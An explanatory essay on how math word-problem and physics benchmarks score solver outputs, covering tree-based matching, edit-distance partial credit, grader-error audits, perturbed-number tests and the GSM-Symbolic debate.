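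Copying the extra symbols into the paths would produce new false negatives, because the program assigns the symbols at random and two identical trees may carry different ones. The scorer would instead have to try each way of pairing the × nodes of one tree with those of the other, much as Upadhyay and Chang's algorithm does with the slots of two templates.

Another option is to compare pairs of numbers. *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems* (2016) represents an expression as a tree and records, for every two numbers, the operator where their branches meet. It proves that all trees of a certain restricted kind for the same expression have the same operator for each pair. In Dana's reference, one of the 13s meets the 10 at a ×. In 13 × 13 + 10 × 3 − 40, both 13s meet the 10 at the +, so comparing pairs would reveal the mistake.

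Partial scores below 1 are also doubtful. The expression 13 × 10 × 3 − 40 multiplies hours by hours and gives Dana $350. The reference contains all four of its paths and only one other, so the expression's IoU is 0.80, higher than the 0.67 for the solver whose only error was the direction of the spending.

Multiplying out also makes some misread numbers lower the score more than others. If a solver writes 13 × (11 + 3) − 40, with 11 in place of 10, the expression shares 4 of 6 paths and scores 0.67. If it writes 14 × (10 + 3) − 40, with 14 in place of 13, the expression shares 3 of 7 paths and scores 0.43, because the wrong number appears twice after expansion.

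MTree accuracy doesn't have these problems as long as the scorer compares whole trees, which is how Bin and colleagues define it.

### What the gap on Math23K consisted of

Bin and colleagues scored six solvers on the 1,000 test problems of Math23K. Seq2Seq writes an expression symbol by symbol, GTS and Graph2Tree build binary trees, and DeductReasoner combines two quantities at a time. SUMC-Solver and the paper's own MWP-NAS produce MTrees. These two have no expression accuracy score because one MTree corresponds to many written expressions. All figures are percentages.

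| Solver | Expression accuracy | MTree accuracy | Final-answer accuracy | MTree IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 51.7 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 62.99 |
| GTS | 64.4 | 75.3 | 75.7 | 82.77 |
| Graph2Tree | 66.0 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 83.53 |
| DeductReasoner | 76.4 | 83.6 | 84.3 | 88.86 |
| SUMC-Solver | – | 82.4 | 82.9 | 87.26 |
| MWP-NAS | – | 83.9 | 84.4 | 89.91 |

GTS's final-answer accuracy is 11.3 points higher than its expression accuracy, a difference of 113 problems. Using MTree accuracy instead of expression accuracy reduces the gap by 10.9 points. Across the four solvers scored on both expression accuracy and MTree accuracy, the reduction is 91% to 98%. Nearly all the solutions that had the correct final answer but failed exact matching were therefore the reference solution in another form.

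Bin and colleagues then looked at the test problems with a right answer but no tree match, and found only six. In three, the solver lost credit because the reference expression was wrong. In two, the solver's expression was wrong but gave the right answer by luck. They don't explain the sixth. The six probably come from a solver other than DeductReasoner, which must have had at least seven such problems given its gap of 0.7 points.

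A solver at this level gets roughly 800 of 1,000 problems right, so two lucky answers would make about 1 correct answer in 400 a false positive. On the Dolphin-L algebra problems, the rate was about 1 in 5 for the solver trained on equations. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the algebra check also caught right expressions built from the wrong numbers in the text, an error that doesn't show in a tree with plain numbers at its ends. Still, on Math23K the final answer was a much better guide to whether the expression was valid than exact matching was. For GTS, exact matching produced more than 100 false negatives, while checking only the answer seems to have produced a few false positives.

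We can also use the table to estimate roughly how far off the failures were. A solution with a matching tree has an IoU of 1, so we can subtract those and average over the rest. For GTS this gives (82.77 − 75.3) / (100 − 75.3), or 0.30. The figure is 0.28 for SUMC-Solver, 0.37 for MWP-NAS and only 0.11 for Seq2Seq. If IoU measures closeness accurately, the wrong expressions from MWP-NAS were closer to the reference than those from SUMC-Solver, a difference that final-answer accuracy doesn't measure. Given how IoU treats Dana's $350, I would not put much weight on such small differences.

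### The same gap read as diversity

Other researchers have treated the gap as a merit. In *Expression Syntax Information Bottleneck for Math Word Problems*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022) subtract expression accuracy from final-answer accuracy and call the result "Diversity". They count any expression that gives the right answer as a valid solution, so every right answer whose expression doesn't match the reference adds to the score.

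On Math23K, GTS has a diversity of 10.8 points by this measure and their own best solver has 12.4. They added a training objective to encourage varied solutions, which raised diversity to 13.5 points but lowered final-answer accuracy from 85.9% to 85.4% and expression accuracy from 73.5% to 71.9%. Per 1,000 problems, the solver got 5 fewer answers right and matched 16 fewer reference expressions, which is an improvement of 11 by this measure.

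Xiong, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistent Reasoning for Solving Math Word Problems*, report a solver with a final-answer accuracy of 86.8% and an expression accuracy of 73.5%. They take the difference as a sign of strong generalisation, arguing that a model can produce a different but equivalent expression only if it has understood the problem rather than relied on superficial cues in the text.

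The tree comparison supports part of this, since most of the unmatched expressions on Math23K were valid. But the gap measures how often a solver's expressions differ from the reference, not how diverse they are. A solver that always multiplied out its brackets would have a large gap even though it always followed the same rule. It also takes little understanding to write 25 ÷ 20 × 50 where the reference has 50 × 25 ÷ 20, an example from the second paper.

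The size of the gap also depends on more than the solver's versatility, because a solver with more right answers has more chances to differ from the reference. As a share of right answers, the gap is 14.3% for GTS and 14.4% for the best solver in the first paper, so the apparent advantage almost disappears.

The gap depends even more on the dataset. In the comparison by Lan and colleagues, the gap for GTS is 10.8 points on the Chinese problems of Math23K, but only 3.5 on SVAMP, 2.2 on ASDiv-a and 0.6 on MAWPS-s, which are all in English. This is probably because some collections have references in a more uniform style. It is less likely that GTS understands Chinese problems deeply and English ones hardly at all, especially as it got 84.1% of the answers right on MAWPS-s. Reported gaps can differ even for the same solver on the same dataset. For the 2018 solver with normalised equations, Xiong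 and colleagues list a gap of 6.6 points on Math23K, while Lan and colleagues measured 2.8.

The most serious objection to the measure is that a solver's diversity goes up when it reaches the right answer with a wrong expression. Such lucky answers seem to be rare on Math23K, but on a test where they are common, a solver could look versatile because its reasoning is bad. Subtracting expression accuracy from MTree accuracy would avoid this, because a wrong expression would no longer count.

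### Limits of the tree, and a way around it

Multiplying out brackets doesn't give every pair of equivalent expressions the same form. Suppose one pipe fills a pool in 2 hours and another in 3. Together they take 1 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) hours, or equivalently 2 × 3 ÷ (2 + 3). Both equal 1.2, and both formulas work for any two times. But neither has a bracket to multiply out, and the conversion steps above turn them into different trees. Bin and colleagues run SymPy's simplification before the expansion, which can give such pairs the same form. The simplification is heuristic, though, so it doesn't guarantee one form for every set of variants.

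The conversion failed for about 0.2% of problems, including two in the test set. For those two, the scorer kept the original form of the reference. The method covers only the four basic operations, plus powers that can be written as repeated products, so a formula with a sine or a logarithm has no MTree.

Shao, Huang and Huang (2022), in *Chaining Simultaneous Thoughts for Numerical Reasoning*, don't require equations to follow an agreed form. They replace the numbers in the problem with random ones 100 times and accept an equation if it gives the same result as the reference each time. The template test for algebra problems uses the same idea. Shao, Huang and Huang's test accepts both pool formulas and all three solutions to Dana's problem. It rejects 13 × 13 + 10 × 3 − 40, because the wage times itself plus the product of the hours rarely equals the pay for two days. The test works with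 any operation that a computer can evaluate, but it gives no partial credit.

### After the small solvers

The solvers in these comparisons were small networks trained to output only an expression, sometimes with a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa to read the problem. A large language model usually writes several steps in prose, so a scorer would first have to assemble them into one expression. That may be why MTree accuracy and MTree IoU seem not to have been used in published evaluations of large language models. *A unified M-tree self-correction solver for math word problems* (Ma, Liu and Huang, 2025) reports its gains in final-answer accuracy, although its solver generates MTree codes and repairs them over several rounds.

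*Learning Mathematical Rules with Large Language Models* (2024) tests whether a language model can multiply out brackets, and scores each expansion by the share of its terms that are correct. An expansion with 5 correct terms out of 6 scores 5/6 instead of 0. This resembles path overlap, but it compares whole terms instead of paths. Because a term keeps its factors together, such a score would distinguish 13 × 10 + 13 × 3 from 13 × 13 + 10 × 3.

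*Tool-Augmented Hybrid Ensemble Reasoning with Distillation for Bilingual Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) defines a metric called "computational accuracy". A program extracts the operations from a model's solution, carries them out, and compares the result with the reference value, to within a millionth. Because the program compares only the result, the metric has the same weakness as final-answer accuracy.

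Strict comparison with one reference is still used. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) reports final-answer accuracy separately from what it calls derivation accuracy, which requires both the intermediate operations and the answer to be correct. The scorer marks an output wrong if it is longer than the reference solution, even if the extra steps are valid.

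## Physics formulas: partial credit by edit distance

The answer to many physics problems is a formula, and the solution is the series of equations leading to it. Comparing formulas therefore tests only the final answer, unlike comparing expressions in an arithmetic word problem, where the expression is the solution and its value is the answer. But a formula gives a scorer far more to compare than a single number does.

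*PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 such problems, from high-school to Physics Olympiad level. One asks for the tension in a string, and the answer is T = 2mg + 4mv²/l, where m is a mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, v a speed and l a length. A solver may write the answer in any equivalent form, but a decimal approximation doesn't count.

Each answer receives two scores. Accuracy is 100 for a formula equivalent to the reference and 0 for anything else. The Expression Edit Distance (EED) score also gives some points, but always fewer than 60, to a wrong formula that resembles the reference.

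### How the score works

1. A program takes the formula from the model's answer, written in the typesetting language LaTeX, and converts it for the computer algebra package SymPy.
2. SymPy simplifies the answer and the reference, on the assumption that every symbol stands for a positive number.
3. If SymPy finds the two formulas equal, the answer gets 100.
4. If not, the program draws both as expression trees and computes the edit distance between them.
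5. It divides this distance by the number of nodes in the reference tree. The result is the relative distance r.

The score is then

- 100 if the formulas match,
- 60 − 100r if r is above 0 but below 0.6,
- 0 otherwise.

An answer also gets 0 if anything goes wrong on the way, for example if the program can't read the formula.

The tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turn one tree into the other. Each change can insert, delete or relabel a node. When a node is deleted, its branches move up to the node above. Inserting a 2 turns 2L sin ωt into 2L sin 2ωt, so the distance is 1. The first tree has 7 nodes, so r is 1/7 and the score is 46.

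There are far too many possible sequences of changes to try them all. The Zhang–Shasha algorithm, which Kaizhong Zhang and Dennis Shasha published in 1989, finds the distances between small parts of the two trees and uses them to calculate the distances between larger parts, up to the whole trees. For any two parts, it can delete the last node of the first, insert the last node of the second, or match the two nodes. Matching adds nothing to the distance if the labels agree. The algorithm adds the distance for each option to the distance already found for what remains, and keeps the lowest total. For formulas of ordinary length, this takes less time than simplifying them.

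The tree for 2mg + 4mv²/l has a + at the top and two branches below it. The first branch is a × joining 2, m and g, which makes 4 nodes. The second is a × joining 4, m, v² and 1/l. SymPy stores v² as a power with v and 2 below it, and 1/l as a power with l and −1 below it, so this branch has 9 nodes. Including the +, the tree has 14 nodes. If a solver writes 5 instead of 4, one label changes, r is 1/14, and the score is about 53.

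This assumes that the simplifier leaves the formula in that form. If it factors the formula, the reference becomes 2m(gl + 2v²)/l, which has 15 nodes. A solver that writes 6 instead of 4 then gets 2m(gl + 3v²)/l, which is one change away and again scores 53 points. But a solver that writes 3 instead of 4 gets m(2gl + 3v²)/l, which is three changes away because the 2 has moved inside the bracket, and the score drops to 40.

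### A discount for whole terms

The terms of a sum in physics often stand for separate effects. One of Qiu and colleagues' examples is an electric potential,

V = −E₀r cos θ + Q/(4πε₀r) + p cos θ/(8πεr²),

whose terms come from an external field, a charge and a dipole (a pair of opposite charges). A solver that forgets the dipole has made one mistake, but its tree lacks 14 of the 33 nodes. The program can therefore insert or remove a whole subtree of x nodes at a cost of

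min(x, 0.6(x − 5) + 5).

The first five nodes each add 1 to the edit distance, and each further node adds 0.6. The missing dipole term therefore adds 10.4 instead of 14, which raises the score from 17.6 to 28.5. When the number of nodes, x, is more than five, the total is 0.6x + 2. This is always above 60% of x, so deleting the entire formula still earns 0 points.

The discount doesn't make up for differences in the length of missing terms. A solver that gives the string tension as 4mv²/l omits the weight, losing a 4-node term and the +, and scores 24 points. One that gives 2mg omits the term for the motion, which has 9 nodes, along with the +. The discounted edit distance is then 8.4, so r is exactly 0.6 and the answer scores zero.

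Scores can't always be used to distinguish coefficient errors from structural ones. On the project's web page, Qiu and colleagues interpret scores between 30 and 60 as errors in a coefficient and scores below 30 as errors in structure. But if the reference answer is 2L, which has 3 nodes, an answer with the wrong coefficient scores only 27. An answer that omits the external field from the electric potential has a structural error but scores 43.

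### Are 500 problems worth 1,500?

Qiu and colleagues claim that 500 problems scored with EED separate models as well as about 1,500 scored right or wrong. To estimate this, they drew 1,000 random samples from the actual results, with repeats allowed, and measured how much each model's score varied from sample to sample. They divided the standard deviation of each score by the score itself, which gives its coefficient of variation, or CV. This shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so they defined

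efficiency = (CV of accuracy / CV of EED)².

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, the two CVs are 5.38% and 3.47%, and the efficiency is 2.4. The average efficiency over 19 models is 3.04, which makes 500 problems equivalent to about 1,500. Weak models raise this average. The efficiency is between 2.2 and 2.7 for the four models with the highest EED scores, but 4.9 for the weakest, which got 0.7% of the answers right.

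This measure improves whenever scores go up, even if the extra points carry no information. Suppose a scorer gives every wrong answer 20 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy of 36.65 then becomes a score of 49.32, almost the same as its EED score of 49.40. The standard deviation falls from 1.97 to 1.58, because right and wrong answers are now only 80 points apart. The efficiency is 2.8, which is better than EED's, although the new score separates models no better than accuracy does. Qiu and colleagues noticed a version of this problem when they raised the ceiling for wrong answers from 60 to 70. The average efficiency rose to 4.2, and they called the apparent gain an artefact.

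It seems fairer to compare the gap between two models with its uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are 11.6 points apart on EED, with an uncertainty of 2.3, and 11.8 points apart on accuracy, with an uncertainty of 2.6. The gap is 5.0 times the uncertainty for EED and 4.5 times for accuracy, so 500 problems scored with EED separate the two models about as well as 600 scored for accuracy. By the same calculation, accuracy would need 2.9 times as many problems as EED to separate Gemini 2.5 Pro from OpenAI's o3 equally well, but only 0.8 times as many to separate o3 from o4-mini. Partial credit helps with some comparisons, but the figure of 1,500 looks much too high.

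Partial credit can also reverse the order of two models. Qiu and colleagues report that accuracy and EED rank the models almost identically, but o3-mini and GPT-4.1 are an exception. At its low reasoning setting, o3-mini got 8.1% of the answers right and scored 25.3 on EED, while GPT-4.1 got 13.2% right and scored 23.7.

### SEED: equations, intervals and units

*CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 520 questions in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. Some answers are equations, intervals or lists of values, which EED was not designed for. The paper's version, the Scalable Expression Edit Distance (SEED), treats each type differently.

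- For an equation, it moves everything to one side and compares the resulting expressions.
- For a list, it scores each entry and takes the average.
- For an interval, it scores the two ends and takes account of whether each end belongs to the interval.
- For a number, it converts units and allows for rounding.

SEED can also read matrices, derivatives and inequalities, and it cleans up irregular LaTeX before the comparison.

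In an example from the 2026 conference version, Wang, Huang and colleagues compare two wrong equations with a reference whose tree has 13 nodes. The first has an extra term on the left, which takes one change to correct, so SEED gives it 60 − 100/13, or about 52 points. The second has 0 on the left, which takes 9 changes to correct, so it gets 0 points. EED gave both equations 100, probably because it compared only the right-hand sides, which are the same in all three equations. Both scores of 100 are false positives even if only the final answer is judged.

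Moving everything to one side can make equivalent equations look different. For example, x = 2y and x/2 = y become x − 2y and x/2 − y, which differ by a factor of 2. Unless the program allows for a constant factor, it will treat a correct equation as a near miss.

Wang, Huang and colleagues compared SEED with expert ratings of model answers and found a rank correlation of 0.90. The language model GPT-4o, used as a judge, reached 0.56, and a simpler set of rules from another benchmark reached 0.41. This is good evidence that SEED handles the answer types in its own benchmark, but weaker evidence for the partial scores, because a scorer can get a high correlation largely by distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

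### Close formulas and close reasoning

Partial credit makes sense if a solver whose formula is nearly right has also reasoned nearly correctly. Suppose a solver answers the string problem with 2mg − 4mv²/l. The program changes 4 to −4 and gives 53 points. The solver may have lost a sign while copying a line, or it may have treated the motion as reducing the tension, which is backwards. If it writes 4mv²/g for the second term, again only one label changes, although the term is no longer a force and can't be added to 2mg. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that EED treats all nodes alike and ignores physical dimensions, and they suggest adding a check on units. Similarly, path overlap gives high scores on arithmetic problems to some expressions that make no sense in the story.

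Qiu and colleagues also looked for the first mistake in seven models' solutions to 50 problems. Most first mistakes came after the model had understood the physical set-up. Of these, 87% to 99%, depending on the model, involved introducing an equation that didn't follow from the earlier ones. For example, a model might apply conservation of angular momentum to a system where magnetic forces exert a torque. Only 1% to 13% were slips in manipulating equations. They didn't analyse near misses separately, but these results give little reason to assume that a nearly correct formula usually comes from a slip.

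One problem in *CMPhysBench* is to find the average lifetime of a particle that decays into two identical lighter ones. The reference answer begins with 8π. OpenAI's o3 gave the same formula with 32π, which scored 77.5 points under SEED. That is above EED's ceiling of 60, so some near misses evidently score higher under SEED. o3 made a physics error by setting the decay amplitude to μ, the strength of the interaction, when it should be 2μ because the two lighter particles are identical. The calculation squares the amplitude, so the lifetime came out four times too long. DeepSeek-V3 made the same mistake and then a second one, in an integral, which halved the result. Its answer began with 16π, which is closer to the correct value than o3's, but scored 55 points.

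Another problem asks how far a liquid rises between the plates of a capacitor. The reference is

h = (ε − 1)E²/(8πρg).

DeepSeek-V3 answered ε₀(ε − 1)E²/(2ρg), which got 36.5 points. This is the same law as the reference answer, but in SI units. The reference uses the older Gaussian units, in which 1/(4π) takes the place of ε₀. The instructions forbade new symbols such as ε₀, so there is a case for taking marks off, but the physics is right. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also got 36.5 points, although its height was twice the correct one because it set two energies equal where it should have minimised their sum.

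### What a program can recognise as equal

Both scores depend on recognising a correct answer written in an unfamiliar form. A program can always do this if the formula contains only numbers and symbols combined by the four basic operations, as the string tension formula does. The program writes each formula as a single fraction, cross-multiplies, expands the products and compares the terms.

No program can always tell whether two formulas are equivalent once they can contain functions like sines and absolute values. In 1968, Daniel Richardson studied expressions in one variable x that combine rational numbers, π and the logarithm of 2 with sines, exponentials and absolute values. He proved that no program can decide for every such expression whether it is zero for all x. The same limit applies to checking equivalence, because A equals B exactly when A − B is zero.

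The proof starts from a class of equations for which no program can always decide whether a solution in whole numbers exists. Because sin πx is zero exactly when x is a whole number, a formula with sines can express the requirement that a solution be whole. From such an equation, one can construct a function f that stays above 1 if there is no solution and drops below 1 somewhere if there is one. The expression |f − 1| − (f − 1) is zero wherever f is at least 1 and positive wherever f is smaller. A program that could always tell whether this expression is zero everywhere could also tell whether the equation has a solution, so no such program can exist.

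The theorem doesn't prevent a program from handling nearly every formula in a physics exam. SymPy's simplification tries many rewriting rules to find a short result. Its equality test combines simplification with numerical evaluation, which works much like the random-number tests for word problems. If the values of the two formulas agree, SymPy tries to prove that their difference is zero, but the result may be undecided. Accuracy on *PHYBench* includes only answers confirmed to be equal to the reference, so an undecided case counts as wrong.

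Assuming that all symbols are positive makes the work easier, because √(q²) then simplifies to q. This is harmless for masses and lengths. But an electric charge q can be negative, in which case √(q²) equals −q, and a program that treats it as q can produce a false positive.

Some scorers now use a language model to decide whether two formulas are equivalent. *SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that recover formulas from data. If the model Opus 5 judges a recovered formula equivalent to the true one, the score is 1. Otherwise, the score is half the geometric mean of three measures: the similarity of the formulas' trees, the choice of variables and the choice of operators. A formula that scores zero on any of the three gets no partial credit.

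### The 2026 audit

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026), an audit of six physics benchmarks by physicists, found that automatic checking failed far more often than the theory would suggest. On four benchmarks, including *PHYBench*, the physicists reviewed only answers that the benchmark's grader had marked wrong. On the other two, they reviewed questions regardless of how the model had scored. One *PHYBench* problem has a ball resting on three others, with a rope around the lower three, and asks for the tension in the rope when each ball weighs P. EED gave 0 points to the answer from GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, which was P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom of that fraction by √6 gives the reference answer, √6P/18.

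The score of 0 suggests that the program probably failed before it compared the trees, perhaps while reading the LaTeX. Even if the program had missed the equivalence, only two numbers in a tree of six nodes would differ, which would leave 27 points. Richardson's theorem doesn't explain the failure, because computer algebra handles such square roots easily.

Three of the six benchmarks, *PHYBench*, UGPhysics (undergraduate problems) and PRISM-Physics, draw on existing exercises and exams or have problems of similar difficulty. PRISM-Physics also has a method for scoring steps, which the audit didn't use. Ansari and colleagues took 100 questions from each of the three. GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each *PHYBench* question and one at each question from the other two. On *PHYBench*, the reviewers examined the 56 questions on which it never got full marks. The reviewers decided whether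 the fault lay with the question or its reference answer, with the automatic grader, or with the model.

| Benchmark | Questions marked wrong | Faulty question or reference | Grader error | Model error | GPT-5.6-Sol before correction (%) | After correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PHYBench* | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0 | 94.6 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0 | 92.1 |

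The model was at fault in only 4 of the 152 cases, and the grader or the benchmark was at fault in the other 148. On PRISM-Physics, the grader rejected a set of answers about a diver slowing down in water even though they differed from the reference only in notation, such as bx/m for (b/m)x. On PHYBench, one reference answer simplifies to zero whatever the data. Qiu and colleagues had reported similar faults in an older benchmark, OlympiadBench, where they found 14 of 36 sampled physics questions doubtful.

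Grader errors were much rarer on UGPhysics, where a language model helps the rule-based program judge whether answers are equivalent. They were also rare on the expert-written physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where the reviewers traced 4 of 98 rejections to the grader, 8 to the model and 86 to the questions or reference answers.

The percentages in the table are averages over four attempts, from separate runs. Between the first figure and the second, Ansari and colleagues removed the questions they had found faulty and replaced each benchmark's grader with a language model. For *PHYBench*, removing 13 of the 100 questions could raise GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 26.5% to at most 30.5% (26.5 correct answers out of 87), assuming it had never scored on the removed questions. Nearly 60 of the 64 points must therefore come from the change of grader and from chance differences between the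 runs.

A faulty grader can also distort comparisons between models. Before the correction, Gemini 3.1 Pro led on *PHYBench* with 46.5%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol with 26.5%. Afterwards, GPT-5.6-Sol had 90.2%, Gemini 89.9% and Fable 87.6%. The initial 20-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6-Sol presumably came mostly from how they wrote their answers. Partial scores are also harder to interpret, since the average can include partial credit for right answers that the grader didn't recognise.

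Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected questions across the four benchmarks audited this way, including Humanity's Last Exam, and agreed on 71% of them. A third person settled the disagreements. Most were about whether to blame the question or the grader, which doesn't affect the model's record. On the three benchmarks in the table, only nine disagreements were about whether the model was at fault. If all nine had been decided against it, it would have been wrong in at most 13 of the 152 cases. The reviewers saw an AI system's preliminary review first, which may have influenced them.

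A more serious limitation is that on these benchmarks the audit covered only answers marked wrong, so it could find false negatives but not false positives. Nobody checked the 44 *PHYBench* questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had received full marks. If some of those answers matched a faulty reference answer, they still count as correct. The reviewers also judged only final answers, so a correct formula at the end of an invalid derivation would have passed.

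## Asking the same question with different numbers

A solver is less likely to reach a correct formula by accident than a correct number, because a formula has to hold for every value of its symbols. An examiner can get some of the same protection against lucky answers on a numerical test, without reading the solutions, by asking each problem again with different numbers and giving credit only if the solver gets every version right.

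The solver that adds price and number gets the right answer for 2 pencils at 2 dollars each, but for 5 pencils at 3 dollars each it answers 8 instead of 15. New numbers also reveal when a solver takes a number from the wrong part of the text. In the algebra problem with the sum of 67, one solver took the 2 from "two numbers" instead of from "2 more than 4 times the smaller" and still got the right answer, 54 and 13. If the problem says "7 more" instead, the right answer is 55 and 12, but this solver still answers 54 and 13. Upadhyay and Chang needed annotated derivations to detect this mistake, but with new numbers a second answer key is enough.

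### What five versions are worth

Suppose an invalid derivation has probability g of giving the right answer on each version of a question, independently of the other versions. The probability that it gives the right answer on all k versions is then gᵏ. For g = 0.2 and five versions, this is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If 20% of a solver's derivations are valid, a single correct answer has a 56% probability of coming from a valid derivation. With five correct answers out of five, that probability rises to 99.9%.

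Versions of a question are not independent tests if they share whatever makes a wrong method work. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) describes students who work out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and putting a minus sign in front. This correctly gives −3, but the rule fails on (−5) − (−8). It works whenever the first number is further from zero. If the examiner always puts that number first, these students pass any number of versions. If the order is random, they pass five versions about 3% of the time.

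Flawed reasoning also leads to the right answer far more often on some problems than on others. In the same study, two question types accounted for 71% of the cases in which students did this. An average value of g does not show such differences. If g averages 0.2 because one wrong method in five always gives the right answer and the other four never do, 20% of invalid derivations will still pass all five versions of a question.

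A template's writer can accidentally make the varied numbers depend on each other. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) replaces the numbers in competition problems with variables. In one problem, two cyclists start 45 miles apart and ride towards each other, and the solver must find how far the first has gone when they meet. The template varies the speeds but makes them always add up to 30 miles per hour, so the cyclists always meet after an hour and a half. A solver that multiplies the first speed by 1.5 and ignores the second is right every time. Another template varies the slopes of two lines but keeps the angle between them at 45 degrees, as in the original problem, so a solver that has memorised the answer 45 passes every version.

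A solver with a valid method can also fail under the all-or-nothing rule. If it slips on 5% of the versions, it gets all five right only 77% of the time.

### The same test for database queries

Researchers who build programs that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, face the same choice of scores. They can compare the program's query with a reference query, but this rejects correct queries that are written differently. For example, one query can select the latest date directly, while another sorts the dates from latest to earliest and takes the first. They can also run both queries on one database and compare the results, but this accepts some wrong queries. If the question asks for people aged 34 or over, a query for people over 34 gives the same result unless someone in the database is exactly 34.

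In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) build a suite of databases and run the queries on all of them.

1. Make near misses of the reference query by changing one thing at a time, such as replacing "at least 34" with "over 34" or dropping a condition. A query has 94 near misses on average.
2. Fill databases with random entries, and mix in the values from the reference query and values close to them.
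3. Keep a database if it separates the reference from a near miss that none of the databases kept so far can separate.

A solver's query counts as correct if it gives the same result as the reference on every database in the suite, which averages 42 databases per query. On the databases supplied with the original test, 5% of the near misses gave the same results as their references. Less than 1% still matched after 1,000 random databases, and most of those were equivalent to the reference.

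Zhong and colleagues then scored 21 systems on 1,034 questions and used the suite to measure how often the other two scores were wrong. Comparing the queries clause by clause wrongly rejected 2.6% of them on average, and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. It also wrongly accepted 0.5%, because it ignored some variable names. Comparing results on one database wrongly accepted 6.5%, and 11.0% on the hardest questions. To check the suite, they read 100 queries that it had accepted but the clause comparison had rejected, and found that all 100 were correct.

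The suite can still miss rare cases. Only a database with an entry of exactly average age can distinguish "younger than average" from "no older than average", and none of the random databases had one. But random data seem much more informative than the data supplied with a test, as the Schwartz–Zippel lemma would suggest for polynomials. A single random database would have given the same verdicts as the full suite on all 21 systems.

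A database program writes its query once, and the computer can then run it without slips on any number of databases. A language model that answers in prose has to solve each new version of the question from the start, so a wrong answer may come from a slip rather than a faulty method.

### Right answers without the question

For *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (2021), Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal trained three solvers in the usual way, then deleted the question from each test problem, leaving only the story. The best solver, Graph2Tree, still got 77.7% of the answers right on MAWPS and 64.4% on ASDiv-A, two collections of simple English problems. With the question included, it scored 88.7% and 82.2%.

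Anyone who reads that Jack had 8 pens and gave 3 to Mary can guess what the question will be, but a solver that guesses the question will go wrong when the examiner asks something else. The researchers also built a solver that had no information about word order, and it scored 77.9% on MAWPS. If John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses, this solver multiplies and gets 24 letters. If John delivers 3 letters at every house and 24 letters in all, it multiplies again and gets 72 houses. In both cases it chooses multiplication based on the word "every".

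Patel and colleagues made 1,000 new problems, called SVAMP, by varying 100 problems from ASDiv-A. They asked a different question about the same story, changed or added information, or reordered the facts. Many of these changes call for a different calculation, so SVAMP tests more than whether a solver can handle new numbers. Graph2Tree was again the best solver but got only 43.8% right. It scored 78.3% on problems with two numbers in the text and 25.4% on those with three, where it often had to decide which numbers to use.

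### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the idea to language models. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, turned each into a template, and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Unlike Yao and colleagues, they reported the average score over all versions and didn't require a model to get every version right. In another set, they added a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

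They tested 25 models. These are some of the scores, in percent.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores varied from one set of 100 versions to the next and were mostly lower than on the original problems. They suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data and could not reason logically.

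ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, disputes most of this. The variation is no larger than chance predicts. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and Gemma2-9b-it's scores had a standard deviation of 3. The original score is also uncertain, because it comes from only 100 problems. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results may be due to a copying error, because Gemma-7b (one of the three) and Llama3-8b (the one that improved) have exactly the same scores on the new versions as their instruction-tuned counterparts, although their original scores differ from their counterparts' by 17 and 13 points.

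In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend a test that treats the original score as exact. Nearly all the drops they examined are significant under this test, but they accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Neither test seems quite right, because the original score is not exact and the critics' test for single models does not account for both sets of problems coming from the same templates. That omission makes a real drop harder to detect. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the models, let difficulty vary by template, and found a significant change for 8.

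The new versions also have larger numbers. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, but the template draws a total between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated from a separate addition test that numbers closer to the original would raise Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting this problem's arithmetic right from 82.1% to 86.6%. That 4.5-point gain is not far from the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but one template isn't enough to show that larger numbers explain the drop. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the same change would add less than one point.

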